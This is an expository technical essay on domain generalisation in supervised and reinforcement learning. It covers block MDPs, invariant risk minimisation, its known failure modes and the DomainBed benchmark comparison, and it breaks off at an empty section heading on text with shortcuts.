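# Training on several environments to separate domain-invariant from domain-specific information, and the limits of this in reinforcement learning

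## The argument and the terms it needs

Domain generalisation is the machine learning problem of training a model on data from several sources so that it works on data from a source not used in training. For example, engineers might train a robot arm to pick up a mug using camera images, in one room with a red wall and another with a blue wall, then move it to a room with a green wall without further training. If they trained it only in the red room, the red wall would be in every image in which the arm succeeded, and the neural network that controls the arm could come to depend on it. Across the two rooms, the right way to reach for the mug stays the same while the wall colour changes, so a learner that keeps what stays the same and discards what changes should also cope with the green wall.

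The reasoning comes from supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples to predict labels. The survey *Domain Generalization* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2021) traces the problem to 2011 work by Blanchard and colleagues on blood samples. Software trained to sort past patients' cells did badly on new patients, whose measurements followed a different distribution, and collecting training data from each new patient was impractical. Muandet and colleagues later named the problem domain generalization. Researchers have since applied the reasoning to agents, which are programs that act and learn from the results.

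The argument is most convincing when the rooms differ only in the wall. Training domains usually differ in other ways too, such as where the mug stands or how slippery the table is, and the new room has peculiarities of its own. The central question is whether the argument still holds when there are such differences.

### Domains, seen and unseen

Zhou and colleagues define a domain as a joint probability distribution $P(X,Y)$ over inputs and labels. Each domain is a source of data with its own pattern of which inputs occur and which labels go with them. The learner trains on examples from a finite number of domains and is tested on a domain with a different distribution. Papers on agents often call a domain an "environment".

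Something has to connect the training domains to the new one, and theorists usually suppose that both belong to a larger family. *Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization* (2026) has the current form of this set-up: the training domains are a random draw from the set of all possible domains, with the same number of examples from each. The aim is good performance over the whole set. "Good" has two common meanings. Write $\mathrm{err}_D(h)$ for the share of mistakes that a predictor $h$ makes in domain $D$, $\mathcal{G}$ for the family of domains, and $\mathcal{P}$ for the distribution from which domains come. The average-case and worst-case measures are then

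$$\mathbb{E}_{D\sim\mathcal{P}}\,[\mathrm{err}_D(h)] \qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_{D\in\mathcal{G}}\,\mathrm{err}_D(h).$$

A predictor's average error across domains can differ greatly from its error in a single domain. Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, point out that a predictor with an average error of 0.25 may be perfect in three quarters of the domains and always wrong in the rest. The average is therefore little assurance that a robot will work in the particular kitchen where people install it.

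Dwork and colleagues say a learner must master "universal laws" and separate them from "idiosyncratic patterns". The only relation they assume among the domains is that some single predictor has tolerable error (at most 0.3, in their example) in all of them. They ask how many domains a learner must sample for its predictor to do tolerably well in nearly every new one. A learner can achieve this by choosing the predictor with the smallest worst-case error across the training domains. The number of domains it needs depends on a quantity of order at most $d\log(1/\alpha)$. Here $\alpha$ is the gap between the best achievable error and the target, and $d$ is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that the available predictors can label in every possible way.

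This result is encouraging in principle because anything learnable within one domain is also learnable across a family of domains. It is less useful to the engineers with two rooms, who chose the rooms because they were available, not by random sampling. The value of $d$ is also enormous for a large neural network. The requirement shrinks drastically if the domains are very similar, but then there is little to generalise across. A learner with two or three training domains therefore needs stronger assumptions about what the domains share.

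Domain adaptation, a related problem, is easier in one respect, because the learner may use some data from the target domain, such as a batch of unlabelled photographs of the green room. Domain generalisation does not allow this.

### Acting from images

A classifier labels an image in a single step, whereas an agent's task takes many. At each step the world is in some state $s$, which for the arm consists of its joint angles and the mug's position. This state is hidden from the agent, which receives an observation $x$, the camera image, and chooses an action $a$, a command to the motors. The world then moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $p(s'\mid s,a)$, and the agent receives a reward, perhaps 1 when the mug leaves the table and 0 otherwise. Such a task is called a Markov decision process, or MDP, because the next state depends only on the present state and action.

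The rule by which the agent picks its actions is its policy, $\pi$. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy by trial and error to raise the expected return, which is the sum of rewards over time, usually with later rewards counting for less:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t\Big], \qquad 0\le\gamma<1.$$

When observations are images, the network normally has an encoder $\phi$, which turns the image $x$ into a much shorter list of numbers called the representation, and a policy, which chooses actions based on $\phi(x)$. Most attempts to remove irrelevant detail work on the encoder, because if $\phi(x)$ contains no information about the wall's colour, the policy's actions can't depend on that colour.

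Agents are usually tested for domain generalisation zero-shot, meaning that the trained policy is run in a new domain without further training there. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) give the standard definition in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The learner trains on one set of task versions, with a fixed budget of interaction, and is scored by its expected return on another set. The definition allows a policy with memory to adapt during a single attempt in the test domain, but excludes learning from one attempt to the next.

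### The block MDP

The block MDP is the assumption that best suits the coloured walls. *Provably efficient RL with Rich Observations via Latent State Decoding* (Du, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2019) introduced it for a different purpose, to study how an agent can explore a single environment efficiently. A block MDP has a finite set of hidden states $\mathcal{S}$, a finite set of actions $\mathcal{A}$, a possibly infinite set of observations $\mathcal{X}$, transition probabilities $p(s'\mid s,a)$, and an emission function $q(x\mid s)$, which gives the probability of each observation in each hidden state. Rewards, where the task has them, depend on the hidden state and the action. *Provably Sample-Efficient RL with Side Information about Latent Dynamics* (2022) gives the example of a robot that receives camera images and lidar readings, where the hidden state is the robot's location and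 orientation.

The defining condition is that each observation determines its hidden state, so the observations fall into separate blocks, one per state. A perfect decoder therefore exists, a function $f^*$ with $f^*(x)=s$ whenever state $s$ produced observation $x$. Without this condition, the task is only partially observable. If the gripper hides the mug from the camera, for example, one image fits several states, which may call for different actions. Du and colleagues concede that the condition looks severe, but argue that efficient learning requires it if rewards can depend on the hidden state in arbitrary ways. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a good decoder reduces the problem to a small one with only as many states as there are hidden states, however many images the camera can produce.

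Zhang, Lyle and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs*, extended the definition to several domains. All domains share the same hidden states, actions, dynamics and rewards, and only the emission function $q_e$ differs for each domain $e$. They write the image as $x=q_e(\eta,s)$, where $\eta$ is everything irrelevant that appears in it. In their example of a robot washing dishes in a kitchen, $s$ is where the dishes are and how dirty they are, and $\eta$ includes the wallpaper.

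The blocks must also stay separate across domains, meaning that if state $s$ in one domain and state $s'$ in another can produce the same image, then $s$ and $s'$ must be the same state. This is easy to violate, for example if the second room's camera mirrors its images. An image with the mug on the left then corresponds to a mug on the left in one room and on the right in the other, so no single decoder can be correct for both.

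### Why some assumption is unavoidable

No method can generalise to arbitrary new domains. Any training method applied to the red and blue rooms produces one policy. Suppose that policy could then face either of two green rooms that look exactly alike, where lifting the mug earns a reward in one and a penalty in the other. The policy receives the same pictures in both, so it acts the same way, at least until the first reward arrives, and any gain in one room is matched by a loss in the other. The red and blue rooms give no information about which green room the engineers will find. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "no free lunch" theorems, according to which no learning method beats the others across all possible problems, and they expect that a change which improves generalisation in some settings could harm it in others.

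The block MDP excludes the room with the penalty, because all domains share the same rewards. But Zhang and colleagues note that the problem can still be arbitrarily hard if the domains have no images in common. For example, if each camera scrambles its pixels by its own fixed scheme, every image still determines its state, yet learning to read two schemes doesn't help with a third. The emission functions therefore have to overlap in some orderly way. In the simplest case, the observation is a list of relevant variables followed by a list of irrelevant ones, and an encoder that keeps only the first list works in every domain.

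Kirk and colleagues sorted 55 benchmark environments by what varies from one version of the task to another, which helps show how often the tasks researchers use fit this description. Most environments vary in more than one way, so the counts for each kind of variation overlap.

| What varies | For the robot arm | Environments (of 55) | Does a block MDP allow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations | Wall colour, lighting | 29 | Yes |
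| States | Where the mug stands at the start | 42 | Yes, if the hidden states and dynamics are common to all domains |
| Dynamics | Weight of the mug, friction of the table | 19 | No |
| Rewards | Lift the mug, or push it aside | 20 | No |

Only 10 of the 55 benchmarks vary the observations alone, as in the coloured wall example, even though benchmark designers can hold everything else fixed if they wish. The same survey sorts methods into three groups: those that make the training data more like the test data, those that deal with the differences between the two, and those that address optimisation problems specific to reinforcement learning. Learning an invariance from several domains belongs to the second group.

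### The four premises

Set out in full, the argument for training on several domains has four premises.

1. Something sufficient for the task is invariant across all domains.
2. The training domains vary in every irrelevant feature that will change at test time.
3. Within the training data, the irrelevant features and the domain label carry no information about the task-relevant ones.
4. The training method finds the invariant solution rather than another that fits equally well.

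If all four hold, the policy should work in the new domain.

Premise 1 requires a representation to contain enough information for the task and to preserve what the domains have in common. *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle* (Yao, Rancati and colleagues, 2024) builds its theory on the same two requirements. Each is trivial to meet alone, since the raw image is sufficient for the task and an encoder that outputs zero for every image is invariant. In a block MDP, the hidden state meets both. *Domain Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2021) concludes that one policy can then be optimal in every domain. The thesis *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) adds that, if the encoder recovers the hidden state, a policy that is optimal in the training domains is also optimal in the test domains. The premise fails if the arm should lift the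 mug in front of the red wall but push it in front of the blue one, because an encoder that discards wall colour then discards information the task requires.

Premise 2 concerns which features vary across the training domains, and this matters more than the number of domains. A hundred rooms with different wall colours but the same ceiling lamp provide no evidence about the effect of changing the lamp, and a policy that depends on the lamp's shadows will pass every test in those rooms. Zhang and colleagues explicitly replace the requirement of a large number of domains with a requirement on the kinds of domain in the training set. Yao and colleagues need a similar assumption to prove that a method recovers the invariant part. They assume that any encoder that includes a varying feature detectably breaks the invariance, but including a feature that never varied in training would not break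 it.

How far the test values lie from the training values also matters. Kirk and colleagues distinguish interpolation, where each feature takes a value inside its training range, from extrapolation, where it does not. They place new combinations of familiar values between the two. They rate extrapolation to a new member of an unordered set as the hardest case. Testing on green after training on red and blue may well be an example. The learner has to conclude from two colours that colour is irrelevant, when the evidence equally supports the conclusion that red and blue are interchangeable.

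Premise 3 is about what goes together in the training data. Write $s$ for the task-relevant features, $\eta$ for the irrelevant ones and $e$ for the domain. The premise then requires

$$p(s\mid \eta, e)=p(s).$$

Suppose the mug always stood on the left in the red room and on the right in the blue room. The walls vary, as premise 2 requires, but the mug's position varies with them. The policy could then learn to reach left whenever the wall is red, relying on a spurious correlation, which is a link that holds in training but may not hold elsewhere. The engineers could try to prevent this by alignment, which means training the encoder until pictures from the two rooms give similar representations. But the mug's position identifies the room as reliably as the wall does, so this training pushes the encoder to discard information about both.

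A block MDP does not guarantee this premise. The thesis on learning dynamics mentions an irrelevant variable that copies the hidden state from one step earlier. For example, a screen on the wall that showed the scene with a short delay would not influence the mug, but it would predict the mug's position almost perfectly. Some methods need only a weaker form of premise 3. Invariant risk minimisation, a way of training classifiers, is meant to tolerate a spurious correlation as long as the correlation changes between training domains.

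Premise 4 is the one premise that a description of the data cannot settle. A large network has room for two separate policies, one for red pictures and one for blue, and such a pair can earn the full return in both rooms yet behave unpredictably in front of a green wall. Ordinary training, known as empirical risk minimisation or ERM, pools all the data and minimises the average error without regard to domain. Its objective gives the divided solution and the invariant one the same score. It may even give the divided solution a better score, because an invariant predictor need not be the best in any domain. Dwork and colleagues say that theirs has reasonably low error in each domain but not necessarily the lowest. Something else therefore has to favour the invariant solution, whether an extra term in the objective, the design of the network or a tendency of the training process. Good results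 on new pictures from the training rooms do not prove that it has done so, because according to the thesis an agent can generalise well to those pictures and still fail catastrophically in a new domain where a spurious correlation no longer holds.

### Data that the agent collects for itself

In supervised learning, the data exist before training starts, so whoever assembled them can check whether the mug stands on the left equally often in both rooms and, if it does not, discard or add pictures until it does. A reinforcement learning agent produces its data as it learns, so an arm that has not yet learned to grip has no pictures of a mug in the air. Du and colleagues write $\mathbb{P}^\pi(s)$ for the probability of reaching state $s$ under policy $\pi$. The dependence on $\pi$ is the difficulty, because changing the policy may change the frequency of every state.

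An agent has some advantage because it observes events in order and can intervene in them. In the thesis's example, an agent can observe that the rain comes before the umbrellas open, while a model given isolated snapshots can learn only that the two occur together. According to the thesis, this removes many, but not all, of the ambiguities about cause and effect.

An agent's performance affects the data it collects, and that data affects its later performance. Kirk and colleagues observe this loop in methods that alter the training images. An alteration that makes the agent worse during training also changes the data it goes on to learn from, so the alteration has to be timed carefully. The same loop can make premise 3 false. Suppose the arm makes faster progress in the red room. Soon its pictures from the red room show the mug in the gripper, while those from the blue room show it on the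 table, so the wall colour now carries information about the hidden state. The state distribution, which is how often the policy visits each hidden state, then differs between the domains, even if the mug's starting position, the dynamics and the rewards are the same in both rooms and the block MDP holds exactly.

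## Invariant risk minimisation in image classification

The best-known version of the argument is in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019), which uses the example of classifying photographs of cows and camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert. A network can therefore do well in training by labelling green landscapes "cow" and beige ones "camel", but it then misclassifies a cow on a beach.

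A learner given all the photographs in one pile has no reason to prefer the animal's shape over the grass. But suppose the photographs come from two countries, and 80% of cows stand on grass in one and 90% in the other. The link between grass and cows is strong in both countries but differs in strength, while cows have the same shape in both. A learner that knows where each photograph came from can use this difference. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that engineers usually throw this information away by shuffling the data from all sources before dividing them into training and test sets. The makers of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, mixed their writers in this way, which hid which features were stable from one writer to the next.

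### Invariant causal prediction

The idea comes from invariant causal prediction, a statistical method that Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen proposed in 2016 for finding the causes of a quantity $Y$ among a list of measured variables. Suppose the domains differ because something has interfered with the other variables, but not with the way $Y$ arises from its direct causes. The relation between $Y$ and those causes is then the same in every domain, but the relation between $Y$ and its effects may change. The method regresses $Y$ on subsets of the variables, separately in each domain, and looks for subsets whose regression errors have the same distribution in every domain.

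Arjovsky and colleagues give a small example, in which $X_1$ causes $Y$ and $Y$ causes $X_2$:

$$X_1 \leftarrow \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2),\qquad Y \leftarrow X_1+\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2),\qquad X_2\leftarrow Y+\mathcal{N}(0,1).$$

The noise level $\sigma^2$ is 10 in one training domain and 20 in the other. Fitting a least-squares regression separately in each domain gives these coefficients:

| Variables used to predict $Y$ | Coefficients when $\sigma^2=10$ | Coefficients when $\sigma^2=20$ |
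|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ only | 1 | 1 |
| $X_2$ only | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.048 and 0.952 |

Only the regression on $X_1$ has the same coefficient in both domains. ERM uses both variables and puts most of the weight on $X_2$, a copy of $Y$ with little noise. That is the best choice for these two domains. But if a new domain changes how $X_2$ arises, for instance by fixing it at a million, ERM's predictions become very inaccurate, while the regression on $X_1$ works as before.

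Two other methods also fail here. Minimising the worst error across the training domains is equivalent to ERM with different weights on the domains, so it also relies on $X_2$. Alignment fails because $X_1$ is more spread out in the second domain. An encoder that passed on just $X_1$, the one variable it should keep, would give representations with different distributions in the two domains, and alignment would penalise it for that difference.

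Invariant causal prediction fails on the example because the errors of the correct regression are larger in the noisier domain. Images are even harder for the method, because it needs variables that could plausibly be causes, and a single pixel is not such a variable. The original version also handles only linear relations, and the number of variable subsets it has to test doubles with each additional variable. Zhang and colleagues later applied the idea to block MDPs.

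### One classifier for every training domain

Invariant risk minimisation, or IRM, trains an encoder instead of searching through subsets. Let $\phi$ be the encoder, $w$ the classifier that turns its output into a prediction, and $R^e$ the average loss in domain $e$. The encoder is acceptable if a single classifier is optimal in all the training domains at once. Among the acceptable encoders and their classifiers, IRM chooses the pair with the lowest total loss:

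$$\min_{\phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e} R^e(w\circ\phi)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w\circ\phi)\ \text{ for every training domain } e.$$

For the usual loss functions, the constraint means that the expected label given the representation, $\mathbb{E}[Y\mid\phi(X)=h]$, is the same in every training domain where the value $h$ occurs. If the representation included the grass, this expectation would differ between the two countries, because grass is stronger evidence of a cow in one than in the other.

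The constraint allows a representation to be more common in some domains than in others. For example, one country may have more calves than the other, as long as a calf-shaped animal is equally likely to be a cow in both. This is why IRM needs only the weaker form of premise 3, which allows a spurious correlation that changes between training domains.

The exact problem is hard to solve, because checking a single encoder means solving a separate optimisation problem in every domain. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replaced the constraint with a penalty. They fixed the classifier as multiplication by $w=1$, so that the encoder's output is already the prediction, and measured whether a small change in $w$ would reduce the loss in each domain:

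$$\min_{\phi}\ \sum_{e}\Big[R^e(\phi)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w|w=1}R^e(w\cdot\phi)\big\|^2\Big].$$

The gradient is zero in a domain if slightly strengthening or weakening all the predictions would not reduce the loss there. The penalty has weight $\lambda$, and $\lambda=0$ gives ERM. "Invariant Risk Minimization" also considers penalising the distance between the classifier and the best one for each domain, but this penalty does not fall smoothly to zero as the encoder shrinks an unwanted feature towards zero, because the best classifier compensates with an ever larger coefficient.

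For linear models, Arjovsky and colleagues proved that invariance across the training domains extends to all domains if there are enough training domains and they differ enough. The theorem requires roughly $d-r+d/r$ training domains, where $d$ is the number of inputs and $r$ is the rank of the representation, or the number of independent quantities it keeps. With 100 inputs and a rank of 10, that is 100 domains. Arjovsky and colleagues call this requirement pessimistic, and could not prove a similar theorem for nonlinear models.

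The domains also have to differ in the right way (premise 2). Two random halves of one dataset don't meet this premise, because they follow the same distribution. Splitting the data by an arbitrary variable produces different domains, but it can introduce new spurious correlations or destroy the invariance that the method is supposed to find.

### Coloured digits

The standard demonstration of IRM uses coloured versions of the MNIST digits, which the network has to sort into 0–4 and 5–9. Arjovsky and colleagues labelled each image correctly, then flipped 25% of the labels at random, so a classifier that uses only shape can be right at most 75% of the time. They then coloured each digit red or green according to its label, with random exceptions, so that the colour agrees with the label in 80% of images in the first training domain, 90% in the second and 10% in the test domain. A classifier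 that uses only colour is therefore 85% accurate across the training domains and 10% accurate in the test domain.

| Method | Accuracy in training domains (%) | Accuracy in test domain (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| IRM, with the gradient penalty | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| ERM on grey images | 73.5 | 73.0 |
| Best possible invariant classifier | 75 | 75 |

ERM relied mainly on colour and did far worse than guessing in the test domain. IRM's training accuracy was about 17 percentage points lower than ERM's, but its test accuracy was within about six points of the colour-blind network's.

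The penalty works here because a classifier that relies on colour cannot be correctly calibrated in both domains. Such a network might assign 85% probability to the label that the colour indicates, which is too confident for the first domain, where colour indicates the right label 80% of the time, and not confident enough for the second. Weakening its predictions would help in the first domain and strengthening them would help in the second, so the penalty applies in both. A network that relies on shape can assign 75% probability to its answer and be correctly calibrated in both domains. The trained network did not become perfectly invariant, especially at its most extreme outputs, where it had few examples to learn from.

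This experiment mostly tests premise 4. The digit's shape has the same relation to the label in every domain, which satisfies premise 1, and the reliability of colour varies in training, as premise 2 requires. The strict form of premise 3 fails because colour predicts the label, but the weaker form holds, and ERM still learned to rely on colour.

The result has a serious weakness. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, point out that Arjovsky and colleagues used the test domain to choose the settings for IRM, which would be impossible for a domain that really was new. Arjovsky and colleagues trained IRM networks with random settings and kept the one whose lowest accuracy across the training and test domains was highest, but used arbitrary settings for ERM. When Kamath and colleagues compared networks with random settings, using a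 squared loss, IRM still clearly beat ERM in the test domain. But when they chose among the IRM networks by training objective, the chosen network had a notably higher test loss than a predictor that always outputs zero.

### How many domains are enough

Coloured digits have one misleading feature and two training domains. Photographs have many misleading features, and Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, worked out how many domains IRM then needs. In their model, the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and each example has some invariant features $z_c$ and $d_e$ domain-specific features $z_e$:

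$$z_c\sim\mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_c,\ \sigma_c^2I),\qquad z_e\sim\mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_e,\ \sigma_e^2I).$$

The values $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c$ are the same in every domain, while $\mu_e$ and $\sigma_e$ vary between domains. The learner observes a mixture of the two sets of features, from which it could in principle recover both. It has unlimited data from each of $E$ training domains.

Suppose the mixture is linear and there are no coincidences among the domains. If there are more training domains than domain-specific feature dimensions ($E>d_e$), every useful linear solution that satisfies the IRM constraint ignores the domain-specific features, and IRM works as intended. If $E\le d_e$, some solution satisfies the constraint and has a lower training error than the best purely invariant classifier, even though it uses domain-specific features. Minimising the IRM objective therefore does not select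 the invariant classifier.

The proof looks for a weighted sum of the domain-specific features, $p^\top z_e$, that is equally strong evidence in every training domain. When a feature is normally distributed in this way, the best coefficient for it is twice its mean divided by its variance. With $p$ of length 1, the sum has mean $p^\top\mu_e$ and variance $\sigma_e^2$ when $y=1$, so its best coefficient is the same everywhere if

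$$p^\top\mu_e=c\,\sigma_e^2\qquad\text{for every training domain } e,$$

with the same constant $c$. This is one linear equation per domain, and $p$ has $d_e$ entries to adjust. As long as there are no more domains than features, some $p$ satisfies all the equations. An encoder can then output $z_c$ together with the sum. One classifier is optimal for this representation in all the training domains, and the extra evidence makes it more accurate there than any classifier that uses $z_c$ alone.

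For example, suppose the misleading features in the animal photographs are the greenness of the ground and the brightness of the sky, each with a variance of 1. For cows, their means are 2 and 1 in the first country, and 1 and 2 in the second. For camels, the means have the opposite signs. Each feature is more informative in one country than in the other, but their total has a mean of 3 for cows in both. A classifier that relies on the total passes the invariance test but fails in a third country where the means for cows are −2 and −1. If the third country had been in the training set, no weighted sum of the two features would have passed.

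Premise 2, as stated, is therefore too weak for IRM. Even if every irrelevant feature varies, some combination of them may stay constant, and ruling this out takes more domains than irrelevant features. Rosenfeld and colleagues expect real image problems to have far fewer domains than that. They also show that, with too few domains, a classifier that uses only domain-specific features can satisfy the constraint and still beat the best invariant classifier in every training domain where the combined evidence is strong enough.

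Adding domains helps less when the encoder is a flexible, nonlinear network. Here, Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed an encoder that works well on almost all the training data and badly elsewhere. In the space of domain-specific features, they drew a ball around the centre of each training domain, large enough to contain nearly all of its examples. The encoder outputs only the invariant features for examples inside the balls, but both invariant and domain-specific features for examples outside them, where the classifier behaves like one trained with ERM.

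On the training data, this predictor is almost identical to the ideal one. Its penalty shrinks exponentially as the number of domain-specific features grows, and telling the two predictors apart would take exponentially many examples. But if a new domain is far enough from the training domains, nearly all its examples lie outside the balls, and the predictor behaves like ERM. If the misleading correlations have also reversed strongly enough, the predictor is wrong on about 97% of these examples.

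This is the same problem as the robot arm with one policy for red pictures and another for blue ones, and it concerns premise 4. The theorem proves that such a predictor exists and incurs almost no penalty, but not that ordinary training would find anything so contrived. Kamath and colleagues also note that the construction depends on training domains that hardly overlap, which lets the encoder memorise where each one lies. Rosenfeld and colleagues go further and conclude that IRM has no real advantage over ERM in the nonlinear case. If the training domains cover the range of possible domains, ERM should do well too, and if they don't, IRM can fail in the same way.

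Toyota and Fukumizu (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization*, proved a more favourable result for the exact IRM problem, without the penalty. They showed that its solution minimises the worst-case error over all domains, without assuming linear relations or normally distributed data. Their main conditions are that every representation that is invariant across the training domains is invariant across all domains, that the training data cover every value of the invariant features, and that the representation has enough dimensions to hold those features. The first condition assumes what premise 2 is supposed to secure, and they say nobody yet knows which training domains would guarantee it in their general setting.

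Kamath and colleagues give a partial answer for simpler cases, where inputs and labels take finitely many values and a few numbers describe each domain. If the probabilities depend analytically on those numbers (a strong form of smoothness), almost any two domains are enough to identify the exact invariances. If the dependence is only continuous, even infinitely many training domains may not be enough, because the pattern can change outside the range they cover.

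### When the penalty accepts the wrong predictor

The gradient penalty only approximates the exact constraint, and Kamath and colleagues found that the difference matters even in a problem with two binary features. They reduced coloured digits to a shape bit and a colour bit, and lowered the label noise from 25% to 10%. Colour matches the label 80% and 75% of the time in the two training domains and 10% of the time in the test domain. Shape now predicts the training labels better than colour does, so the problem looks easier than the original.

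Each predictor outputs a number between −1 and 1. The table gives its confidence in the label that the shape indicates, and its squared loss in each domain.

| Predictor | Confidence when colour agrees with shape | Confidence when it disagrees | Loss in training domains | Loss in test domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 and 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM, exact constraint | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 and 0.18 | 0.18 |
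| IRM, penalty at full strength | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 and 0.17 | 0.38 |

The exact version of invariant risk minimisation does not use colour and has the same loss in every domain. The version with the penalty depends on colour even more than empirical risk minimisation (ERM) does, and has the highest loss of the three in the test domain.

This happens because the penalty imposes only one equation per domain, which holds when rescaling all the predictions together would not reduce the loss. The predictor has two confidence levels to adjust, and four pairs of values satisfy the equations. One is zero confidence throughout, one is the correct solution, and the other two depend on colour. The predictor in the last row is too confident when colour and shape agree and not confident enough when they disagree. These errors cancel in each domain, so rescaling would not reduce the loss. The exact constraint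 rules this predictor out because it requires the right confidence at each output value separately.

Adding more domains would not help, because the penalty leads to the same predictor however many training domains there are, as long as colour disagrees with the label less than 28% of the time in all of them. Premises 1 and 2 hold here, and premise 4 fails because of the approximation. The effect was milder when Kamath and colleagues trained real networks on coloured digits with these proportions. IRM and ERM had about the same test loss, and IRM's disadvantage became clearer in a network that processed shape and colour separately.

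Limited data cause another difficulty, because in a finite sample even a truly invariant feature relates to the label slightly differently in each domain. Kamath and colleagues simulated this by changing the proportions in three training domains by half a percentage point or less. The strictest form of the penalty then left only the predictor that always outputs zero. The weight $\lambda$ therefore has to be large enough to remove the shortcut but small enough to tolerate sampling error. Kamath and colleagues knew of no principled way to choose it.

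They also describe a case in which the exact constraint identifies all the invariant predictors, but IRM can still select a poor one. Two features each have a stable relation to the label when used alone, but no predictor that uses both is invariant. IRM selects the single-feature predictor with the lower loss in the training domains, which can have the higher loss in other domains if its feature takes different values there. Premise 1 requires that something invariant exists, but the argument includes no rule for choosing between two invariant predictors.

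In *Invariant Risk Minimization Games*, Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues (2020) tried to satisfy the exact constraint in a different way, which researchers later adapted for agents. Each training domain gets its own classifier, and the prediction is the average of them all. Training adjusts the classifiers in turn, each one to reduce the loss in its own domain, until they reach an equilibrium where none can improve. At this equilibrium, the average is the best choice for every domain, because changing any one classifier could shift the average by any amount. They proved that, for linear classifiers and many nonlinear ones, the equilibria of this game are exactly the invariant predictors.

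When Ahuja and colleagues ran the coloured digits experiment, the simpler version of the game reached 59.9% accuracy in the test domain, against 62.8% for the gradient penalty. Its results were more consistent, with a standard deviation of 2.7 points over ten runs instead of 9.6. But training did not settle at an equilibrium. On a similar task with coloured pictures of clothing, it swung between a state with about 88% training accuracy, which relied heavily on colour, and one with about 75%, which relied on it much less. They stopped training in the low-accuracy state, using a threshold they chose by looking at the accuracy curve. Their theorem is about the equilibria, but in practice whether premise 4 held depended on when they stopped training.

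### The DomainBed comparison

It was also unclear whether methods like IRM helped on ordinary image datasets, because published comparisons used different networks, datasets and ways of choosing settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, 2020) built a common test called DomainBed, whose first release had seven image datasets and nine algorithms, including ERM and IRM. For each dataset, they held out one domain at a time and trained on the rest. They tried 20 random settings for each combination of algorithm and held-out domain, and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in all.

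Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three ways of choosing among the 20 trained networks. One is to pick the network with the best accuracy on unused images from the training domains. Another is to leave out each training domain in turn and pick the settings that do best on the omitted domains. The last is to pick the network that does best on images from the test domain. They included this last method as an "oracle" and do not regard it as a valid way to run a benchmark, since it uses information that a learner would not have.

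| How the network was chosen | ERM (%) | IRM (%) | Best of the nine (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unused images from the training domains | 67.0 | 66.0 | 67.2 |
| Leaving out one training domain at a time | 63.8 | 62.9 | 64.7 |
| Images from the test domain | 68.9 | 69.2 | 69.4 |

These are average accuracies over all seven datasets. ERM was at or near the top each time, and no method beat its average by more than a percentage point. The best method in each row aligns the representations from different domains. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's version of ERM also beat the best earlier published averages on four common datasets, including Office-Home (pictures of everyday objects in several styles), where it scored 67.5% against 65.5%. They attribute this mainly to a larger network, careful tuning and strong data augmentation (random changes to the training images).

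The study is good evidence that many earlier improvements over ERM came from comparing new methods with a weak version of it, but it is weaker evidence about invariance. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz say that in every dataset except coloured digits, the domain changes what the images look like but probably not which label is right for a given image. If so, these datasets may contain no shortcut that varies between domains for IRM to remove. Arjovsky and colleagues had already expected ERM to do well when a single classifier can be nearly perfect in every domain, which is often possible when people labelled the images by looking at them.

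The augmentation also helped satisfy premise 2 for every method. On every dataset except the two made from MNIST digits, training randomly changed the images' colours and turned one in ten grey. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe augmentation as a way to remove features, since a network trained on the same object in many colours is less likely to rely on colour. ERM with augmentation is therefore not a pure test of what happens when a learner ignores domains.

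On the coloured digits, IRM's advantage over ERM depended on how the network was chosen. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose networks by their accuracy in the training domains, ERM averaged 52.0% and IRM 51.8% over the three possible test domains. When they used the test domain to choose, ERM rose to 58.5% and IRM to 70.2%. IRM had produced better networks, but accuracy in the training domains did not identify them. In the original split, that measure favours colour, because a network that uses colour can reach 85% on new images from the training domains, while one that uses shape can reach only 75%. Premise 4 therefore has to cover the choice of network as well as its training. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz recommend treating any domain generalisation algorithm as incomplete until it specifies how to make that choice.

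Sener and Koltun (2023), in *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk*, suggest another reason why methods with penalties do poorly on such benchmarks. In published results from WILDS, a collection of datasets with naturally occurring differences between domains, CORAL, an alignment method, lost less accuracy than ERM between familiar and new domains on seven of the nine problems. Yet ERM was more accurate in the new domains on seven of the nine, because CORAL was less accurate in the familiar ones. Sener and Koltun think that the penalty interferes with learning the task, and propose minimising the penalty as far as possible without raising the training error.

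They report significant improvements from doing so, but acknowledge that the remedy makes no sense when the training domains contain a strong shortcut. With coloured digits, for example, a classifier that ignores colour must have a higher training error than one that uses it. Whether this higher error is a fault or a necessary result of invariance depends on whether the shortcut will hold in the new domain, which the training data alone can't show.

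### Text with deliberate shortcuts

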